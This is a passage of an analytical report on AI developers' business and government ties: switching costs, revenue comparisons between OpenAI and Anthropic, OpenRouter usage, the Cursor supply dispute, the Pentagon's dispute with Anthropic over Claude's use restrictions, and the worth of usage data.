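OpenAI still has the most popular chatbot, but Anthropic now has more revenue. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that by 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then overtook it by selling coding agents, mostly to companies that employ software engineers. A business that has built a model into its work can bring an AI developer far more money than people who occasionally ask a chatbot questions. The developer's hold on that business depends on the switching cost, which is what the business would lose in money, time or quality by changing supplier.

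### How a model becomes part of a firm

An insurer might want a model to read claims letters and send each one to the right department. A programmer first connects the insurer's software to the developer's API, which might take an afternoon. The team then writes a prompt, looks for letters the model misreads, and revises the prompt until the answers pass a set of tests. Because the model has to look up policies, programmers connect it to the insurer's records, and security staff check what the supplier does with the data. The purchasing department signs a contract, often with a cloud company the insurer already uses. After a few months, the claims staff know which letters the model handles badly and check those themselves.

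To change supplier, the insurer would have to redo some of this work:

| Part of the installation | What changing supplier involves | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | Pointing the software at another address | Shared request formats and gateways |
| Prompts and tests | Rerunning the tests and rewriting prompts that the new model follows badly | A good set of tests that the firm owns |
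| Data connections | Connecting the new model and setting its permissions | Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol |
| Security approval | Reviewing another company's handling of data | Buying through a cloud company the firm has already approved |
| Cloud contract | Waiting for it to end, or losing prepaid credit | A cloud company that sells several developers' models |
| Staff habits | Learning where the new model makes mistakes | Running both models side by side for a while |

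OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that passes requests to many models through one interface. Programmers who use it can swap models without rewriting their software, for a fee of about 5 percent, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. Software written for OpenAI's API also works with DeepSeek's. Companies that would rather route requests internally can buy software for that from firms such as Kong.

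A gateway removes only the easiest of these obstacles. The new model may accept the same request but give a worse answer, as when Alibaba's small Qwen model kept calling a tool that its harness didn't have. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns programmers that their setup isn't portable if their prompts, project rules, tests and stored memory work with only one provider. Changing the address in an afternoon would save the insurer little time if it then needed two months to check the new model's answers.

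Whether a switch is worthwhile also depends on the size of the bill. If switching costs *S* once and saves a share *r* of a monthly bill *B*, it pays for itself after

*S* / (*r* × *B*) months.

Suppose that switching costs $100,000 and the new supplier is 40 percent cheaper. A firm that spends $20,000 a month recovers the cost in about a year, by which time a better model has probably appeared. A firm that spends $1 million a month recovers it in about a week. Large customers usually have more prompts and connections to redo, but the biggest spenders still have the strongest reason to leave unless that work grows as fast as their bill. Polsia, the start-up that moved most of its work to MiniMax, saved $900,000 a month, so it could have spent that much on the move and recovered it within a month.

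### Revenue by developer

OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from press reports. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives quarterly sales, citing The Information for OpenAI's. You and Bye (2026) collected run rates for Epoch AI in *An update on AI’s most important number*. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it exceeds booked sales when a company is growing. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed people who knew OpenAI's finances. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic disclosed its own run rate before listing its shares.

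| Developer | Amount | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in sales | First, second and third quarters | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | $33.24 billion in sales, $17 billion of it in the third quarter | First nine months | Asianet Newsable |
| OpenAI | Run rate over $40 billion | August | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | Run rate of $65 billion | End of July | You and Bye |
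| OpenAI | Recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion a year | Late September | Mills |
| Anthropic | Run rate of about $71 billion, then $81 billion | End of September, then a month later | NDTV Profit |

The $70 billion figure for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with its quarterly sales of $10 billion. It implies sales of about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI sold that much in September, it sold only $4.2 billion in July and August together, less than in two average months of the previous quarter. Mills's sources may have counted contracts that OpenAI had signed but not yet billed. The August run rate of just over $40 billion fits the quarterly sales much better.

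The two companies also count sales differently. According to You and Bye, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only the share it receives from the platform, while Anthropic books the full price. If the customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, OpenAI records $80 and Anthropic records $100. This inflates Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead without it. Even if Anthropic sold everything through cloud platforms, they would have to keep 41 percent of the price to bring its third-quarter sales down to OpenAI's. If half its sales went through platforms that kept 20 percent, Anthropic would still have about $15.3 billion in sales by OpenAI's method.

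OpenAI told investors that its sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Minval Politika. Its total sales rose by $3.3 billion. Unless its other sales shrank, businesses paid OpenAI at most $3.3 billion in the second quarter and $6.6 billion in the third. Anthropic, which focused on business customers from the start, probably earned considerably more from them.

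Anthropic has many customers, but much of its income comes from the largest ones. About 11,900 customers bring in at least $100,000 each, and around 250 brought in at least $10 million each over twelve months. One of Anthropic's investors told The Economist that income from agents follows an "extreme power law", in which the largest customers pay a disproportionate share and the most active engineers at those companies account for most of it. These customers could save the most by switching, and they employ people who know how to do it.

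Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It examined their income from consumer apps, model access, work for businesses and governments, licences, and indirect sources such as cloud services and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August, so the six would earn roughly $10 billion a year. Large groups such as Alibaba presumably earn most of that, because You and Bye put every dedicated model developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion.

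Chinese customers are part of the reason. The LeadLeo Research Institute writes in Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* that Chinese customers expect free software, that companies often approve budgets project by project, and that buyers can push prices down because several good open-weight models are available. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* likewise finds that text models earn little inside China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Some Chinese developers rely on that demand far more than others. MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad and Z.ai earned 9.8 percent, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026).

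### What OpenRouter counts and leaves out

The ranking by OpenRouter usage is very different. In July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that open-weight models from all countries handled 69.1 percent of the tokens he could attribute to an open or a closed model. Yet Fortune (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $106 million.

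Much of the difference comes from prices. If closed-model tokens cost ten times as much as open-weight tokens, open-weight models would process 69.1 percent of the tokens but receive only 18 percent of the spending. The real ratio can be higher. *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg article from April 2026, puts the price of output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about 33 times DeepSeek's. At that ratio, open-weight models would receive about 6 percent of the spending.

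Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are a better measure of leadership than revenue. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI trails Anthropic in sales and has priced its tokens lower. He is right that falling prices can hide growth in how much work a model does. But on OpenRouter, his measure would also put several Chinese companies ahead of OpenAI.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. It handles more than 20 trillion tokens a week, according to the venture firm Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. By March 2026, China alone was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, according to its National Data Administration (cited in Gordon 2026). At that rate, China processes OpenRouter's weekly volume in about three and a half hours.

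UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* explains that large organisations mostly buy directly from developers or through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. Many programmers pay for subscriptions to tools such as Claude Code. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's rankings "kinda misleading" because most people who use Claude probably don't use it through OpenRouter. The rankings also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, which makes open-weight models look less popular than they are. Programmers who want to change models easily are over-represented, because OpenRouter is a gateway designed for that purpose.

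A Menlo Ventures survey of American businesses, however, found that Chinese models accounted for only about 10 percent of their use of open models, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, an Economist article from January 2026. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which benefits if businesses think their peers avoid Chinese models. Wing VC, which concludes that China has "already won the open layer", invests in start-ups, and cheap models would lower many start-ups' costs. The Menlo survey also predates Kimi K3. By July, Fortune reported that American start-ups and even Fortune 500 companies were quietly adding Chinese models to their operations.

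### When other companies run the model

An open-weight developer can gain many users without gaining much control over them. What it keeps depends on who runs the model:

| Who runs the model | Who earns money from its use | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its own API | The developer | Access to current and future models |
| A cloud company, using the published weights | Mainly the cloud company | Future models |
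| The customer, with the developer's paid help | The developer, through fees for installation and support | Support and future models |
| The customer, without help | Suppliers of hardware and electricity | Future models |

LeadLeo explains that when companies run a model themselves or through a cloud, its developer has few chances to charge for use, and that cloud companies and the contractors who install the model build the relationship with the customer. Alibaba benefits even when another company developed the model, because its cloud service sells access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai alongside its own Qwen and charges for the computing power they use. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, so it gains less from publishing Kimi K3's weights.

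Z.ai earns most of its money by helping customers run its models on their own infrastructure. Wu and colleagues put this work at 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue, or about $78 million based on Fortune's figure. LeadLeo considers such projects relatively profitable but expects the opportunity to shrink.

Publishing weights still has advantages. Programmers can try the model for free, modify it and build products on it. If the developer has few chips, other companies can use their own hardware to serve users it would otherwise have to turn away. But rivals also benefit. For example, Gordon reports that Meta trained Muse Spark partly on Qwen.

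An open-weight follower can also weaken the leader's hold on customers without gaining a strong one of its own. Nolan (2026) suggests that American developers may have reached the limit of what customers will pay for their newest models, and that customers are turning to open models instead. If a bank uses a free Chinese model to negotiate a discount from Anthropic, Anthropic loses revenue and the Chinese developer earns nothing.

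### How quickly customers move

Minval Politika reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in one quarter, partly because it offered discounts. Use of Codex, its coding tool, also grew considerably. The market was expanding so fast that OpenAI could have doubled these sales without taking any customers from Anthropic. But OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined sales fell from 43 percent in the first half of the year to 37 percent in the third quarter. The discounts may have kept the share from falling further.

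OpenRouter customers switch models quickly. Tunguz found that token use surges after a launch as programmers test the new model, and that the lead among open models keeps changing. MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek in late 2025 and early 2026, and later launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent displaced them. A model that equals the leader there can apparently win users within weeks and lose them within months. Because OpenRouter is an unusual sample, this probably overstates how fast an insurer would switch.

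Many businesses also use several models, so they can move part of their work without leaving a supplier. A software company might keep Anthropic's best model for difficult bugs and send routine requests to DeepSeek. It would still be an Anthropic customer, but it would pay Anthropic less. The Economist reports that many of the heaviest users have begun moving to cheaper models, which suggests that these partial moves matter.

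As with chatbot users, measuring this would require following the same customers over time, in this case by comparing their bills from all their suppliers before and after a price cut or a launch. A gateway could do this for its own users. The cloud companies have the best records for large businesses, but they also sell the models.

### Refusing to supply Cursor

An AI developer with a hold on its customers can threaten to cut them off. In August 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the rival model Grok, had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier.

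OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12, the latest date its contract allowed, and would not provide future models in the meantime. A clause in the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

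OpenAI also had commercial reasons for withdrawing from Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor could generate a large, well-organised stream of OpenAI's outputs, which SpaceX could use to train Grok by distillation. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the outputs. The withdrawal would also have given programmers who wanted OpenAI's models more reason to use Codex.

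The cutoff would have inconvenienced Cursor's users, but they would still have had other options. They could have entered their own OpenAI API keys, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that these would not have worked with autocomplete, background agents or Cursor's command-line tool. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Truell had an interest in playing down the damage, and that 5 percent may have included some of the hardest work. But Claude remained available, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for it in Cursor.

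OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access on November 12 and announced a new agreement on December 2. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor, renamed Grok Build, offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

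OpenAI may have won those protections because of the threat, but SpaceX had leverage too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. IDC thinks Anthropic's need for SpaceX's chips may explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Anthropic had earlier restricted its supply to another coding tool, Windsurf, when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf.

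A customer that is refused a model loses only the difference between that model and the best replacement it can get. Benchmark parity therefore matters, because the leader's threats to refuse service are weaker if a follower's model is as good, even against customers who have never bought anything from the follower. But the follower or someone else must have enough chips to serve those customers. In July, when Moonshot was turning away new subscribers, it could hardly have served a large company that had lost access to Claude. Once Moonshot's weights were public, any cloud company with spare chips could have done so, and Moonshot could not have stopped it.

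### Whether adoption raises output

Revenue and token counts measure adoption, not how much more customers produce, and the two can differ a great deal. Programmers use some tokens after a launch for tests, and a wordy model uses more tokens for the same job.

You and Bye treat revenue as a sign of how useful AI is, since customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month. Revenue is better evidence than tokens, because companies rarely keep paying large bills for nothing. But some of the money goes on trials, and managers can be wrong about what a tool contributes. Revenue also leaves out most of the value of open-weight models, which customers can run without paying the developer.

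As in AI research, faster coding has a limited effect on a firm's output if the rest of the work takes as long as before. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time a team needs to release a new feature, doubling the speed of coding lets the team release about 18 percent more features. Even if coding took no time, the team would release only about 43 percent more. Measuring output by lines of code would make the effect look far larger.

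The type of work businesses use AI for also matters. LeadLeo writes that large Chinese companies mostly use it for short jobs such as answering customers' questions and drafting advertisements, while foreign users do more programming and professional analysis. If that is right, a Chinese developer could have more business users than an American one and still add less to business output. For example, 30,000 firms whose output rises 1 percent would gain less in total than 10,000 firms of the same size whose output rises 5 percent.

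A large effect on output doesn't necessarily give the developer a hold on the business, either. If the insurer could get the same improvement from three other models, it would depend on AI but not on any one supplier. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff may be unable to stop using a model, even if the model barely improved its work.

A firm could run one experiment to test whether equal benchmark scores carry over to its own work and to measure how much time it would lose by switching models. It would randomly assign some teams the leader's model, others the follower's, and the rest neither, then compare how much finished work each group produced over several months. If the two models raised output equally, the firm could swap them and record how much time each team lost.

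## Comparing ties to armed forces and security agencies

Connecting a model to an army's intelligence system takes far longer than connecting it to an insurer's software, because secret data has to stay on secure networks and a mistake can kill people. A government may therefore find one developer much more useful than another whose model is equally good.

### What a military needs besides a model

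Before an intelligence analyst can use a model to flag every mention of a missile launcher in classified reports, the developer needs a security clearance. Anthropic got one after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The model also has to run on approved computers. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, rates cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. Because the analyst's reports are classified, someone has to host a copy of the model inside a classified network.

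The copy then needs access to the reports. The Pentagon organises intelligence and other data mainly through Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir operates, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, reached classified users largely through Maven, and so through a contractor rather than directly from Anthropic.

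Someone also has to test the model on real reports, since it may miss a launcher or invent one. Analysts need training to catch those mistakes, and commanders need rules, or doctrine, for when to act on what the model flags. If a launcher might become a target, the law and the developer's contract must both allow using the model for targeting.

A high benchmark score shortens few of these steps. Even if Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped every leaderboard, it would have almost no chance of getting an American clearance.

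### Which developers supply the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon brought in Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. The Intercept later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks.

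A $200 million ceiling limits what the Pentagon can spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much. According to its June 2025 notice of OpenAI's award, the department initially set aside slightly under $2 million. Later payments may have been much larger. But even the full amount would have been minor for Anthropic. Over the contract's two years, it comes to $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

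The Pentagon has since made further agreements and opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that launched in December 2025:

| Developer | July 2025 contract | GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million; the Pentagon later cancelled it | Talks failed | First frontier developer there; out by October 2026, according to the Pentagon |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Gemini, from the launch | Agreement, May 2026 |
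| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | ChatGPT, announced August 2026 | Agreement, March 2026 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $200 million | Grok, announced August 2026 | Agreement with SpaceX, May 2026 |

Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026) reports that the May agreements also included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection, and covered Impact Levels 6 and 7. The change was smaller than the list makes it look. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement was the one it had announced in March, and that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified networks. Reflection had not yet released a model.

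The Pentagon's usage figures for GenAI.mil imply light use per person. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* relays the Pentagon's claim in May that 1.3 million people had used it in its first five months and had written tens of millions of prompts. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, the average user wrote roughly one to three prompts a week. People who joined late would have written more per week than this suggests, though still not many.

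*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no API, couldn't read the official's inbox and couldn't be used to build agents. The time saving is one person's estimate, and the statement about agents is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Perhaps other staff had better tools, or the Pentagon counted very simple agents. Either way, the official was describing missing connections around the model, which a better model would not supply.

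### The dispute over Claude's terms of use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

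Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he could choose from many other suppliers, and gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally uses against companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

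Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the war.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached different results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.
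- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever Anthropic's motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban it from the rest of the government.

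The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker reserves the right to decide which lawful orders it will carry out. Thayer (2026) makes it for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The argument applies better to future versions of Claude than to those already installed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control of training and its theoretical ability to push updates.

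That reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the court had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the contracts' wording is as strict as OpenAI's summary, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic.

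The case was still open in late November. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. On November 20, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. His list is much broader than the two restrictions in Judge Lin's account, which also records that Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

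### Who had power over whom

The Pentagon's main leverage was its ability to make other companies choose between Claude and defence work. Its own spending was tiny beside Anthropic's other income. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate. It also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, so the ban had not cut the company off from investors.

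Anthropic had some power too, because the military found Claude hard to give up. Pentagon staff kept using it during a war, after their secretary had called it a security risk. But Anthropic could do little with that dependence. Its restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and it couldn't enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with the model. It could withhold new versions and its engineers' help, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

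As in Cursor's case, good substitutes weakened the supplier's position. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts, and OpenAI agreed within days of the ban to supply classified networks. Benchmark parity among approved suppliers therefore moves power from each developer to the state. It also helps contractors such as Palantir, which kept its role in Maven while the underlying model changed.

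The switch gives a rough measure of how quickly the Pentagon can replace a supplier. Hegseth allowed six months, and the Pentagon said on October 5, after 220 days, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", but people familiar with the system told the BBC that Maven was still using Claude in late September. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had changed the main model while some users kept the old one.

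Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to say the switch went well. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took the delay as evidence that such models are "not just plug and play".

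The seven-month estimate is probably too short for a supplier starting from nothing. If its vetting took as long as Anthropic's, the clearance alone would take 18 months. In an emergency, the Pentagon could move faster by accepting less testing or a worse tool. Michael concluded instead that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

### Early access to cyber models

Governments also want models that can find security flaws before anyone else can exploit them. A cyber team can run such a model on its own code without connecting the model to battlefield data, so this tie can form faster than the one through Maven.

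Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The defence contractor Booz Allen said one analyst had used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would once have taken a larger team several months. The participants reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

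Early access is valuable mainly because it gives defenders time before attackers get a similar model. That might be four to seven months, based on AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. But people still have to approve the repairs, and if each of the 129,000 repairs took only an hour to approve, the work would occupy about 62 people for a year. An attacker with early access needs only a few unrepaired flaws, so a government with early access but few engineers will waste much of its head start.

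The US government pursued Mythos even while it was punishing Anthropic. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" in May, and according to the BBC's sources, Pentagon employees used it throughout the dispute. On December 1, unwire.hk reported that vetted public-sector cyber teams could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud for US government work. Anthropic had more bargaining power with Mythos than with ordinary Claude because fewer rival models could do the same job. That advantage may not last, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also reached the top of AISI's short cyber tasks.

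Government access can also begin before a model's release. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary tests run by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The tests may show the government what a new model can do before its rivals find out. But testing a model doesn't give the agency a right to use it in operations.

### What Chinese procurement records show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) discloses little about which models it uses, so outside researchers rely heavily on its public tenders and contract awards. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many newer private companies also won contracts. The awards covered AI of all kinds,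 and most predate the rise of DeepSeek.

In October 2025, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A US official had told Reuters in June that procurement records for the PLA and related defence organisations referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. The two counts probably cover different sets of records, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products in the documents had been built. Neither count covers 2026, so they can't show whether the PLA has adopted Kimi K3.

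A tender is evidence that a unit wants something, and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither proves that soldiers use the product. Research papers are weaker evidence still. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed, according to Reuters, that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claimed speed doesn't show that the assessments were right or that any headquarters trusts them. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, so real use could be more or less advanced than they suggest.

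Chinese experts have described obstacles that a better model would not remove. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese-language articles by military and defence-industry authors, who worried about a shortage of usable military data, weak sensors and networks, poor testing, and systems that commanders could not trust. Authors seeking money for their projects may exaggerate these problems. But the PLA would need the same data connections and trained staff that the Pentagon needs, and it has had fewer recent wars in which to test them.

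A PLA unit can run DeepSeek's or Alibaba's published weights on its own network, so the developer has no more influence over it than over any other customer that hosts a model itself. A Chinese company would also find it harder to refuse help as Anthropic did, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore better evidence of the PLA's plans than of DeepSeek's influence over the PLA.

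### Separating use from announcements

The same kinds of evidence can help compare developers in both countries:

| Indicator | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Number of people with access | Weekly users and the tasks they finish |
| Networks | An agreement to deploy | A working copy connected to data on a named classified network |
| Budget | A contract's ceiling | Money paid, and funding that continues after the prototype |
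| Exercises | A demonstration by the developer | Repeated use by ordinary units, compared with units that lack the model |
| Operations | An official's general claim | Consistent accounts from users of what the model did |
| Dependence | Officials calling the model essential | The time and disruption involved in removing it |

By these measures, Claude was well integrated in early 2026. It ran on classified networks and inside Maven, several sources described its use in intelligence work and against Iran, and the Pentagon missed its deadline for removing it, but public accounts don't show how much Claude changed the results of any operation. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Two people familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI told the BBC that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months, but they gave no numbers. In May, Reflection had an agreement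 covering the same classified networks as OpenAI but did not yet have a model to run on them.

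## Estimating what data from use is worth

Running a model for many people gives its developer a record of what they ask for and how they react to the answers. One theory is that this record turns a lead in users into a lasting lead in quality, through a loop:

1. More users bring the developer more interactions.
2. The developer trains on these interactions, and the model improves.
3. The better model attracts more users.

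Suppose that each new user improves the model enough to attract *g* further users. If *N* new users arrive for some other reason, the total gain is

*N* / (1 − *g*).

With *g* at 0.1, a million new users become about 1.1 million, so the loop adds little. With *g* at 0.5, they become 2 million. The lead keeps growing on its own only if *g* reaches 1. The size of *g* depends on how much extra data improves the model and how strongly users respond to a better one.

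For the second step to work, the developer also needs permission to use the data and some sign of whether the model succeeded. The lessons must carry over to new tasks, and the returns to more data must not diminish so quickly that a trailing developer with fewer users learns nearly as much.

### What users leave behind

| Data | What it can teach | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Whether someone liked an answer | Few people rate answers, and they may like wrong ones |
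| Follow-up messages | What was missing or wrong | Most contain no feedback |
| Edits accepted or rejected | Whether the work was useful | An accepted edit can hide a fault |
| Full records of agents at work | How an agent reached a result | It is hard to tell which step caused a failure |
| Private business data | How specialists do their jobs | Contracts often bar the developer from training on it |

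These kinds of data overlap. For example, the records of an agent working at a bank are also private business data. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what business customers send through their APIs, but may train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's lead in business revenue therefore doesn't necessarily give it a lead in training data.

A developer or researcher with few users can also pay people for permission to use their conversations. WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations, was built by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. Several of the studies below use it.

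### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor, the code editor that SpaceX bought, has described in unusual detail how it trains on live use. All the results are self-reported.

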